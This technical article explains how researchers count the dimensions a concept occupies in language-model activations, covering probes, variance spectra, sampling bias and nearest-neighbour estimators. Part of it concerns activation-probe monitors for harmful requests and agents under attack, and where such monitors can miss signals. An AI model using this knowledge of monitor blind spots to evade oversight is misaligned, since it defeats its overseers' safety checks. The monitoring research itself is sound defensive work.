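# How many dimensions a concept takes up in a language model, and what that means for monitoring

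## What it means for a concept to take up dimensions

The dimension of a concept in a language model is the number of independent directions the concept occupies in the model's internal states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers have measured it for concepts such as truth, harmfulness, ambition and the days of the week. The dimension is often small, sometimes as low as one, in models whose internal states have thousands of entries. This matters for monitoring because a concept that occupies a single direction should be easy to detect, and developers want to detect harmful requests and deceptive answers using little compute.

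### From text to activations

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates every token's list, mixing in information from the tokens before it, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*, and its length is the model's *width*, written *d*. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers.

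An activation is a point in a space with *d* axes. A *direction* is a unit vector in that space. Multiplying an activation by a direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score for how far the activation lies along that direction. A *subspace* is the set of points reachable by scaling and adding several directions, and its *rank* is the number of independent directions in it. A plane through the origin has rank 2 whether the space around it has three axes or 4,096.

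To locate a concept in a model, researchers need a *concept dataset*, a set of texts labeled by whether the concept is present or which of its values applies. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built one for ambition, with 11,854 examples. They used short passages from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new texts from each, one with ambition and one without. In one pair, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and a woman posts that she needs her followers to see something. The team then used GPT-4o to check the labels and kept only pairs whose two labels were opposite. The pairing is meant to ensure that, as far as possible, the two classes differ only in the concept.

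### Probes and monitors

A *linear probe* is a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries, with one weight per entry. The simplest way to get the weights is the *difference in means*, which Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, write as

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where μ₁ is the average activation of the texts that contain the concept and μ₀ the average of those that do not. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, adjusts the weights step by step until they separate the labelled examples as well as they can. Either way, a successful probe shows that the concept is decodable from the activations. Whether the model relies on it is a separate matter, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. To test for reliance, researchers remove the direction and watch whether the model's behaviour changes.

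Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) studies monitors for AI agents that use software tools. A probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reached an AUROC of 1.000 at detecting exposure to an attack. The same kind of probe reached only 0.629 at distinguishing attacked agents that went on to act unsafely from those that did not. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but a system that blocks things needs one, so the study also reports the false-positive rate at the cut-off that catches 90% of the true cases.

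A probe becomes a *monitor* when someone runs it while the model is in use and attaches an action to its score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how this works for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. Gemini processes the prompt as it would anyway, and the probe scores every token's activation at one layer near the middle of the model. In the plainest version the monitor then averages the scores,

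$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

where *x*ⱼ is the activation of the *j*-th of *n* tokens. If the result passes a threshold, the system takes a protective step before it lets the model continue. A refinement uses two thresholds. The monitor passes low scores, flags high ones, and sends whatever falls between to a second language model with instructions to judge the request. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of cases onward in this way, the pair made fewer errors than the probe or the language model did alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes of this family into live versions of Gemini.

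### Three quantities called dimension

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) observe in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* that researchers mean different things when they place a concept in a subspace, often without saying so. At least three quantities are called a concept's dimension, so each needs its own short name.

The *spread* is the number of directions along which the activations of a concept dataset vary appreciably, regardless of their labels. The *separation* is the number of directions that distinguish the concept's values. To compute it, we average the activations for each value, take the differences between the averages, and count the independent directions among those differences. The *readout* is the smallest number of directions a probe must use to predict the label.

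A small invented case shows that all three can differ. Take a model of width 3 and the concept of grammatical tense. The dataset has nine sentences, one short, one medium and one long in each tense, with these activations:

| Tense | First entry | Second entry | Third entry (short, medium, long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0 | 0 | −2, 0, 2 |
| Present | 2 | 3 | −2, 0, 2 |
| Future | 4 | 0 | −2, 0, 2 |

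The variances of the three entries are 8/3, 2 and 8/3, and no two entries correlate. The activations vary about equally along all three axes, so the spread is 3. The average activations are (0, 0, 0) for the past, (2, 3, 0) for the present and (4, 0, 0) for the future. The differences between these averages span a plane, so the separation is 2. The readout is 1, because a probe that uses only the first entry classifies every tense correctly with cut-offs at 1 and 3.

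Suppose the third entry, which tracks sentence length, instead takes the values −20, 0 and 20. It then accounts for 98% of the total variance, so one direction is enough to reach the 95% threshold and the spread is 1. The representation of tense hasn't changed. The spread and the readout are now both 1, but they refer to different directions, so a probe limited to the direction of greatest variance could only guess the tense.

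A concept with *K* values has *K* averages, and the differences among *K* points span at most *K* − 1 dimensions. A yes-or-no concept such as ambition therefore has at most one dimension when counted over averages, in any model and on any data. For concepts with many values, such as animals or countries, Appapogu and colleagues point out that nobody knows the dimension in advance and that it probably varies a great deal between concepts.

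Real models show the same divergence. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of the variance among them. Yet a single weighted sum of the activation's entries explains 98.5% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.985). The separation is therefore about 6 and the readout is 1. The answer is also 1 in another sense, because the distance along the curve is enough to locate a point on it. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the success of the weighted sum does not mean the model keeps the count on a straight line. When they substituted the average for a different count, changing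 the activations only within the six-dimensional subspace, the model broke its lines in different places.

Published reports of a "low" dimension count different things, so their numbers are hard to compare. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) counts directions among the weight vectors of a set of probes, with a 95% cut-off, and reports a dimension of 1 for harmfulness at all but one layer. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) applies a 98% cut-off to a factual-recall task in Llama-3-8B and gets between 68 and 74, which it calls sharply low-dimensional. Both results are small next to 4,096, the number of dimensions in Llama-3-8B's hidden state.

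### The linear representation hypothesis

Few researchers are surprised by low counts, because most work starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models store features of text linearly. The hypothesis comes from older word-vector models, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims that writers have often treated as one.

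The first is *linear representation*. Each feature *i* has a fixed vector *a*ᵢ, and the activation is the sum of these vectors, each scaled by the strength *z*ᵢ of its feature in the text:

$$x = \sum_i z_i a_i$$

The second is *linear accessibility*. For each feature there is also a probe vector *b*ᵢ whose weighted sum over the activation returns the strength, at least approximately:

$$b_i^\top x \approx z_i$$

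The vector that stores a feature can differ from the vector that reads it. Suppose a model of width 2 stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with cat strength *z*₁ and happy strength *z*₂ then has the activation (*z*₁ + *z*₂, *z*₂). Reading along the cat vector gives *z*₁ + *z*₂, so a happy text gets a higher cat reading than it should. The probe vector (1, −1) gives exactly *z*₁, because it is orthogonal to the "happy" vector. If happy texts are equally common with and without cats, the difference in mean activation between cat and non-cat texts recovers the storage vector (1, 0), while a trained probe can find (1, −1). Linear accessibility, which requires that a linear probe can read the feature, is a stronger claim than linear storage and takes more width to satisfy.

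A feature can be stored linearly without being stored along a single line. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledges that his team's earlier definition conflated the two ideas. He now considers it more fundamental that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, which can also be true of a feature with several dimensions. Work by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, published as *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), prompted this revision. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible because they are independent of each other, and so would a list of dog breeds of which only one applies at a time. The days of the week come much closer to being irreducible. In GPT-2 and Mistral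 7B, two older open models, the seven days sit in order around a circle, and Mistral 7B uses the circle to calculate which day falls a given number of days after another.

A circle spans two dimensions, so the separation for days of the week is at least 2. A detector for Tuesday alone still needs only one direction, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points on the circle from the other six. Olah argues more generally that a single property fixed in advance, which is what a probe detects, still corresponds to a direction even when the feature it belongs to has several dimensions.

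### From a low count to a cheap monitor

Several papers move from simple geometry to a practical safeguard within a few sentences. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that meaning resides in low-dimensional subspaces, then presents a guardrail, a small neural network that reads the model's last layer. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues describe one direction that separates safe from unsafe concepts, then a simple way of enforcing safety. Abdelwahab and colleagues report that probes with fewer than 80 parameters keep good accuracy, alongside the result that probes can serve as "low-cost continuous monitors". At the last layer of Llama-3-8B, their ambition probe was right 88% of the time with 80 parameters and 92% with all 4,096.

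Written out in full, the reasoning has five steps.

1. *The measured dimension is low.* This is a measurement. It holds for one dataset, at one layer, under one rule for counting.

2. *So the concept is simple inside the model.* This is an inference, from the texts in the dataset to everything else that the model might treat as an instance of the concept.

3. *So a linear probe captures it.* As a deduction from the concept's simplicity this is an inference too. Researchers can put a measurement in its place by training the probe and grading it on texts they held back, and most of them do.

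4. *So few labels and little computation suffice.* The claim about computation is close to plain arithmetic. A linear probe on Llama-3-8B needs 4,096 multiplications per token, and the model itself, with its 8 billion parameters, needs roughly two million times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* likewise puts the saving over monitors built from language models at six orders of magnitude. Anthropic, in a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, at almost no extra cost. The claim about labels is an inference until someone trains the probe on smaller and smaller datasets and records where it fails.

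5. *So the monitor will work in use.* This is an inference about texts that nobody has collected yet. The nearest thing to a measurement is a test on material unlike the training data, and Kramár and colleagues ran such tests with very long prompts and with jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around a model's safeguards.

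## Counting dimensions from the spread of variance

Most low counts start from the spread of a dataset's activations. This is convenient to measure with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that needs no labels or training. The resulting count depends on how many texts the analyst uses, which tokens they take from each, and how they reduce several thousand variances to one number.

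### From activations to one number

Take *n* activations from one layer and stack them as the rows of a table with *d* columns. Subtract from every column its own average, which moves the centre of the cloud of points to the origin, and call the result *X*. The covariance matrix is then

$$C = \frac{1}{n} X^\top X$$

and its entry in row *i* and column *j* measures how the *i*-th and *j*-th entries of the activation vary together. The eigenvectors of *C* are *d* perpendicular directions, called *principal components*. The eigenvalue λᵢ that belongs to each is the variance of the activations along it. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, form the variance spectrum, and their sum is the total variance.

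Four summaries of the spectrum are in common use. The *90% count* is the smallest number of leading components whose eigenvalues add up to at least 90% of the total. The other three appear side by side in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a study of an AI agent that browses the web. The *participation ratio* is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

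The *effective rank*, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, turns the eigenvalues into shares of the total and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The *stable rank* of centred data is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1. The total is 10, and the first two components reach 9, so the 90% count is 2. The participation ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5. The eigenvalues' shares of the total are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.64, so the effective rank is about 1.9. The stable rank is 10/8, or 1.25. These values are close because the spectrum is short. The second row of the table below gives the values for a spectrum at the width of Llama-3-8B, with one large eigenvalue and a long flat tail.

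| Eigenvalues | 90% count | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| 1,000, then 4,095 ones | 3,587 | 26 | 1,313 | 5 |
| 4,096 ones | 3,687 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

A paper could therefore report the same activations as 5-dimensional or 3,587-dimensional. The stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than the effective rank, because squaring the eigenvalues gives the large ones more weight than the entropy does. The 90% count has no fixed place in this order.

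The participation ratio has become popular because it is a soft count of dimensions. If *D* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals *D*. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes it but raises the ordinary rank to *D* + 1. However, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that if the participation ratio sets the number of leading components to keep, those components typically cover only 70–80% of the variance.

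The term "effective rank" also refers to two different measures, one computed from eigenvalues and the other from singular values. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the shares from the singular values of the activation matrix, as Roy and Vetterli did. For centred data, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, which raises the count from 1.9 to 2.6 for the eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, and from 1,313 to about 4,019 for the long-tailed example.

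### Too few texts

A sample of *n* centred activations spans at most *n* − 1 dimensions, so no summary can find more than that. The bias sets in well before this ceiling. To see where it comes from, write the participation ratio as an average over pairs of texts. Leaving centring aside, it equals

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x_i\|^2\,\|x_j\|^2}{\text{average of } (x_i^\top x_j)^2}$$

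where both averages run over all *n*² pairs, including the *n* pairs in which a text meets itself. Now let the activations be isotropic noise, equally variable in every direction, with variance 1 along each of 4,096 axes. The numerator is about 4,096², or 16.8 million. In the denominator, two different texts contribute about 4,096 on average, but a text paired with itself contributes about 16.8 million. With 200 texts, one pair in 200 is a self-pair, which adds roughly 84,000 to an average that should be 4,096. The participation ratio comes out at about 191 instead of 4,096. The general formula for such noise is *nd*/(*n* + *d*).

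Chun and colleagues derive a law that covers other kinds of data as well. If γ is the participation ratio an unlimited sample would give, then a sample of *P* texts and *Q* recorded coordinates gives

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

on average, provided that γ is large and that the activations have similar lengths. The term in *Q* is there for neuroscience, where electrodes reach only some of the neurons. A language model's activations are available in full, so only the number of texts matters. With 200 texts, a true value of 50 shows up as 40, a true value of 2,000 as 182, and a true value of 4,096 as 191. A small sample therefore distorts low dimensions only mildly, and makes high ones nearly impossible to tell apart. Even the 11,854 examples of the ambition dataset would put isotropic noise of width 4,096 at about 3,044.

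Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over pairs of different texts. When the coordinates are also a sample, they use only pairs of different coordinates too. Centring adds terms that involve three or four texts at once, so the corrected estimator needs at least four texts. Its numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio has a small bias, which is usually negligible compared with the one removed.

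They first tested the estimator on artificial data with a known dimension of 50 and added noise. With 200 inputs and 100 coordinates, the law predicts an uncorrected value near 29. The corrected estimator stayed at about 50 over a wide range of sample sizes and drifted slightly only when the samples were very small. They then tested it on four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans. The true dimension of these recordings is unknown, so they compared how much each estimate changed as they discarded images or neurons, and found that the corrected estimate changed the least.

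The language-model test used a Llama 3 base model of width 4,096 and recorded the last-token activation for each of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for the number of sentences removed the dependence on sample size, while correcting for coordinates did almost nothing, as the theory predicts. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected ratio was far too low at every layer, though it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The corrected curve had the same overall shape, with finer variation between layers. Comparisons between layers can therefore be valid with a small sample even when the values themselves are inaccurate.

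The correction assumes that the samples are drawn independently. Tokens from the same document are not independent, and neither are texts that a language model wrote from the same template, as in the ambition dataset. The estimator also can't correct for kinds of text missing from the dataset, because γ is the dimension of whatever population the texts came from.

### Measurements across layers

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the components needed to reach several variance thresholds in models from BERT, released in 2018, to Llama 3.1. They used activations at individual words in ordinary sentences. Each cell below gives the number of components needed for 50% of the variance, then for 90%.

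| Model (width) | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (4,096) | 373 / 1,722 | 240 / 2,051 | 35 / 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B (4,096) | 404 / 1,772 | 310 / 2,279 | 41 / 1,550 |
| Gemma-2-2B (2,304) | 216 / 1,129 | 8 / 794 | 11 / 611 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (1,536) | 184 / 835 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B (4,096) | 391 / 1,952 | 1 / 1 | 96 / 1,925 |

Between the first and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the number of directions needed to account for 50% of the variance falls by a third, while the number needed for 90% rises by a fifth. OLMo-2-7B shows the same pattern. A researcher could report that the model compresses its activations or expands them, depending on the threshold. Both descriptions are accurate, because the leading directions take a larger share of the variance and the rest spreads across more directions.

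The middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B look one-dimensional, even at the 90% threshold, but they hold plenty of information that is not reflected in the variance spectrum. In the same study, linear probes identified which of eight grammatical forms an English word had, such as plural or past tense, with an accuracy of about 0.9 or higher at almost every depth.

### Large coordinates, missing centring and the choice of token

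Li and Subramani found that the collapse coincides with a few very large coordinates, which researchers call *massive activations*. Entries in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000 in absolute value, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A single massive activation can account for nearly all the variance. Suppose one coordinate is 8,000 on one token in a thousand and 0 otherwise, while the other 1,535 coordinates each have variance 1. The first coordinate then has a variance of about 64,000, which is 98% of the total. One component is enough to pass the 90% threshold, even though 999 of every thousand tokens differ from each other only along the other 1,535 directions.

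Massive activations also reduce the effective sample size. When activations differ greatly in length, the term 1/*P* in the law of Chun and colleagues becomes 1/(*P*ψ), where ψ is the effective fraction of texts with large activations. If one activation in a hundred is far larger than the rest, ψ is about 0.01, and a sample of a thousand activations has an effective size of about ten.

Forgetting to centre the data has a similar effect, because the average activation then counts as variation. If a cloud of activations has variance 1 in each of 100 directions and its centre lies 30 units from the origin, its participation ratio is 100 with centring and 1.2 without. For this reason, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) defines its activation matrix as centred unless it states otherwise. A reader who compares effective ranks from two papers needs to know whether both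 were computed from centred data.

Centring does not always remove the problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines 65,535 activations from the 12th layer of Pythia-1.4B. After centring, the first component still points close to the direction of the average activation (cosine 0.949). This can happen when activations vary in how far they extend along the average direction, because subtracting the average does not remove that variation.

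The choice of token matters because massive activations tend to occur on particular tokens, especially the marker that opens a text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one such token can make a single direction dominate a text's activations. If *M* is the squared length of that token's activation and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest squared singular value is at least *M*. The leading direction therefore accounts for at least *M*/(*M* + *R*) of the sum of squared singular values, however varied the other tokens are. In a text of 1,000 tokens where one activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least about 91%. If several tokens have massive activations, the effective rank falls to at most roughly the number of those tokens.

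Studies of the same model may disagree because some keep only the last token of each text, which leaves out the opening marker. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) used last tokens from three models and found that the entropy of the spectrum rises through the early layers. It follows the same path as nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension and may explain them. One of the three models was Pythia-6.9B, whose middle layer has a 90% count of 1 in the table above.

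Even among ordinary tokens, the measured dimension depends on position. *Priors in Time* (2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models and reports that it rises steadily with position in the text. The paper also finds that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation. A dataset of one-line statements could therefore give a lower dimension than a dataset of long conversations about the same concept, simply because its tokens come earlier.

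### Variance is not relevance

An analyst can get an accurate spectrum by using more texts and a corrected estimator, centring the activations, and checking for massive activations. But even an accurate spectrum measures only how much the activations vary along each direction, while a probe depends on how far apart the classes are compared with the scatter inside each class.

Suppose a concept has two equally common classes whose averages are +1 and −1 along some direction, with normally distributed scatter of standard deviation 0.2 around each. Separating the classes at zero gives fewer than one error in a million. The variance along this direction is 1.04. If the other directions have a total variance of 10,000, this direction accounts for about 0.01% of the total variance, and an analyst who keeps only the components covering 99% of the variance can discard it without noticing.

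Real signals can lie in directions where the activations vary little. *Fresh in memory* (2025), for example, studies models fine-tuned on one dataset and then on another. A linear probe on the activations can identify which dataset the material came from, even though the two groups overlap completely in a plot of the first two components. The first component covers less than 7% of the variance and the first ten less than 30%, so no massive activation is hiding the signal.

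Even when the first component does dominate the variance, it can be nearly useless to a probe. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested how well Pythia-1.4B's activations predict the entropy of its next-token distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty. The first component explained at most 6% of the variation in entropy, while the full activation explained 74% with or without that component. Most of the other models tested gave similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the first component lowered the figure from 78% to 62%, so the component can't be treated as noise in every model.

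*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that six models from three families need 70–90% of their width to predict the next token, with no sharp point at which further dimensions stop helping. The location of the variance did not predict either result. Where variance was most concentrated, changing the leading directions had no effect on what the models did.

Predicting a narrower target can take far fewer dimensions than the variance is spread across, and they need not be the dimensions with the most variance. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used language-model activations to predict people's brain activity during listening. Directions selected for this purpose predicted it as well as the full activation did, using 1–3% of its dimensions, while principal components needed substantially more.

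### The study of 17 models

The broadest evidence on where concepts lie comes from *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, May 2026), which examined 17 open models from five families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers took 27 concepts from lists of word pairs, such as male and female nouns, countries and capitals, or verbs and their past tenses. For each concept, they fed the model one word at a time and calculated a difference in means by averaging the difference between the two words' final-layer activations over all the pairs.

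They then asked where these directions fall in the spectrum of the model's *unembedding matrix*, the final matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and converts the last activation into a score for each possible next token. They computed the spectrum from these rows without centring them, so "high variance" in their results refers to directions along which the vocabulary's vectors, not the activations, spread widely. They acknowledge that the covariance of activations might show a different structure. The study is often relevant to principal component analysis of activations, but it does not test it directly.

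Their clearest measure counts components from the leading one down until they cover half of a concept direction's squared length, then takes the share of the vocabulary's variance that those components cover. This share averages 0.926 over the 17 models. In a model with that average value, an analyst who kept only the components covering 90% of the variance would lose more than half of the concept direction's squared length. The right comparison is a random direction, which spreads its squared length evenly over all components, while the variance is concentrated in the leading ones. Random directions score 0.758. The gap averages 0.169 but varies a lot between models. It is 0.286 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, practically zero in the two Llama 3.2 models, and −0.116 in OLMoE-1B-7B, whose concept directions lean more towards the leading components than random ones do.

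A second measure, the *Gini deviation*, is negative when most of a direction's length is in the low-variance tail. Concept directions score negative in all 17 models, with an average of −0.282. Random directions also score negative, so this result is less conclusive than it sounds. In the nine Qwen models for which the study lists random directions, they score between −0.161 and −0.207, and concept directions score 0.046 to 0.210 lower.

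Acharya and colleagues saw a possible artefact in their method. The two words of a pair share many properties, so subtracting one activation from the other may cancel whatever they have in common along the high-variance directions. They repeated the measurement in two ways that involve no subtraction:

- They took directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. The average Gini deviation was −0.240 in Gemma-2-2B, −0.276 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.193 in Llama-3.1-8B.
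- They trained logistic-regression probes, which were over 99% accurate on average in two models. The deviation was −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. In Gemma-2-9B the probes failed, with an accuracy of 50% on 25 of the 27 concepts, and the team left that model out.

The probe control is weaker evidence than its tiny p-values suggest. Random directions in Qwen2.5-3B score −0.175, so the probes' −0.185 is barely different. The controls do establish that concept directions don't concentrate in the leading components. There is good evidence that differences in means align with those components less than random directions do in most of the models, but the evidence for probes is weaker.

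To test what the leading and trailing directions do, the team split each concept direction into its part along the top 10% of components and its part along the bottom 10%, added one or the other to the activations, and measured how much worse the model predicted Wikipedia text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top part raised perplexity, the usual measure of prediction error, by 383% and the bottom part by 223%, a difference with an effect size of 1.80 standard deviations. In Gemma-2-2B, the increases were 4.8% and 1.8%, with an effect size of 1.12. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B showed no consistent difference. The team chose which intervention strengths to highlight after seeing all the results, so the effect sizes are probably somewhat inflated.

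The other experiment trained probes to recognise parts of speech from either the top or the bottom 10% of components. Probes on the top components were more accurate in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and less accurate in the two Qwen 2.5 models. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 55% for the top components and 51% for the bottom. Probes on the whole activation reached 78–86% across the models, so grammatical information is spread over the entire spectrum, and neither end holds close to all of it.

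The concepts in this study are contrasts between single words, read at the last layer. Nobody has shown that deception or harmful intent follows the same pattern. But these results show that it is unsafe to assume even a simple concept lies among the top components. Methods that keep only those components rely on this assumption, including scatter plots of two components, compression before storage, and probes restricted to the leading components. A concept that does not show up in any of these may still be linearly readable from the full activation.

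Using the labels before computing a spectrum avoids part of the difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues first averaged the activations for each character count, which cancels most of the variation among texts that share a count. A spectrum of raw activations includes that variation, and it can also give a low dimension count because the texts are alike.

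## Estimating dimension from distances between neighbours

The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where they lie, even if that surface is curved. If activations lie along a bent line, their intrinsic dimension is one, because the distance along the line is enough to locate any point on it. A variance spectrum counts straight directions, so it includes every direction the line bends into. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours, which requires no labels or variance threshold.

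### Why distances depend on dimension

If points are spread evenly along a line, the number within a distance *r* of one of them doubles when *r* doubles. On a flat sheet the number is multiplied by four, and in a solid block by eight. In general, the count grows as *r* to the power of the intrinsic dimension. This also holds on a curved surface if *r* is small compared with the bends, because a small enough piece of the surface is nearly flat.

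The same rule determines how much farther away the second neighbour is than the first. On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as their first. In many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball is near its edge, so a point's nearest neighbours are all at about the same distance from it. In 100 dimensions, half of all points have a second neighbour less than 0.7% farther away than their first.

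### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, the most widely used estimator. TwoNN uses only the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours.

The derivation treats the points as falling independently at random, with the same density throughout each small neighbourhood. Let *D* be the intrinsic dimension and ω the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *D* dimensions. The ball that reaches to the first neighbour and the shell between the first and second neighbours then have the volumes

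$$v_1 = \omega r_1^D, \qquad v_2 = \omega\,(r_2^D - r_1^D)$$

These volumes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, like the waiting times between random events. Dividing one by the other gives μ^*D* − 1, so ω cancels. The chance that one such exponential variable is more than *s* times another is 1/(1 + *s*), whatever the density, so the density cancels as well. Putting *s* = *t*^*D* − 1 gives

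$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-D}, \qquad t \ge 1$$

This is a Pareto law in which *D* is the only unknown. It implies that log μ has an average of 1/*D*, so the estimate is the number of points divided by the sum of the log ratios:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mu_i}$$

Here are five invented texts with the distances from each activation to its two nearest neighbours.

| Text | First distance | Second distance | Ratio | Log ratio |
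|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.095 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.262 |
| C | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.336 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.588 |
| E | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.099 |

The log ratios add up to 2.380, so the estimated dimension is 5/2.380, or about 2.1. A shortcut in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) uses only the middle ratio, and log 2 divided by log 1.4 is also about 2.1. The estimate is rough because there are so few points. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) show in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that replacing *n* with *n* − 1 removes a bias. This lowers the estimate here to 1.7, but it would hardly matter with thousands of texts.

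Text E alone accounts for almost half of the sum. Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the sorted ratios and leave out the largest 10% to limit the influence of such points. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, this changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. On a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.01 either way. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the best of the methods that treat small neighbourhoods as flat.

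Near-duplicate texts in a concept dataset can distort the estimate. If every text has a near-duplicate half as far away as its next neighbour, every ratio is 2 and the estimate is 1/log 2, or about 1.4, whatever the dimension of the rest of the data. Datasets built from matched pairs, such as the ambition dataset with its two texts per template, could produce a low estimate for this reason.

### More neighbours and the choice of scale

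Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel had already proposed an estimator in 2004 that uses the first *k* neighbours of a point:

$$\hat{D}(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k}{r_i}\right]^{-1}$$

This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of *D* that makes the observed distances most probable. Averaging the inverses of the points' estimates and inverting the result gives a single estimate for all the points. With *k* = 2, this is TwoNN. Using more neighbours reduces the random error but requires the density to be constant over a larger neighbourhood. For 10,000 points with an intrinsic dimension of 20, the variance formula of Denti and colleagues gives a standard error of 0.2 with two neighbours and about 0.05 with twenty.

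Denti and colleagues also introduced GRIDE, the generalized ratios estimator, which compares two neighbours that need not be the nearest. The usual choice is the *k*-th and the 2*k*-th. If μ is now the ratio of these two distances, the quantity *s* = μ^*D* − 1 again compares the volume of a shell with that of the ball inside it, and its density is

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{B(k,k)} \cdot \frac{s^{k-1}}{(1+s)^{2k}}$$

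where *B*(*k*, *k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer searches for the *D* that best fits the observed ratios. With *k* = 1 this is TwoNN again, and a larger *k* measures the same points at a coarser scale.

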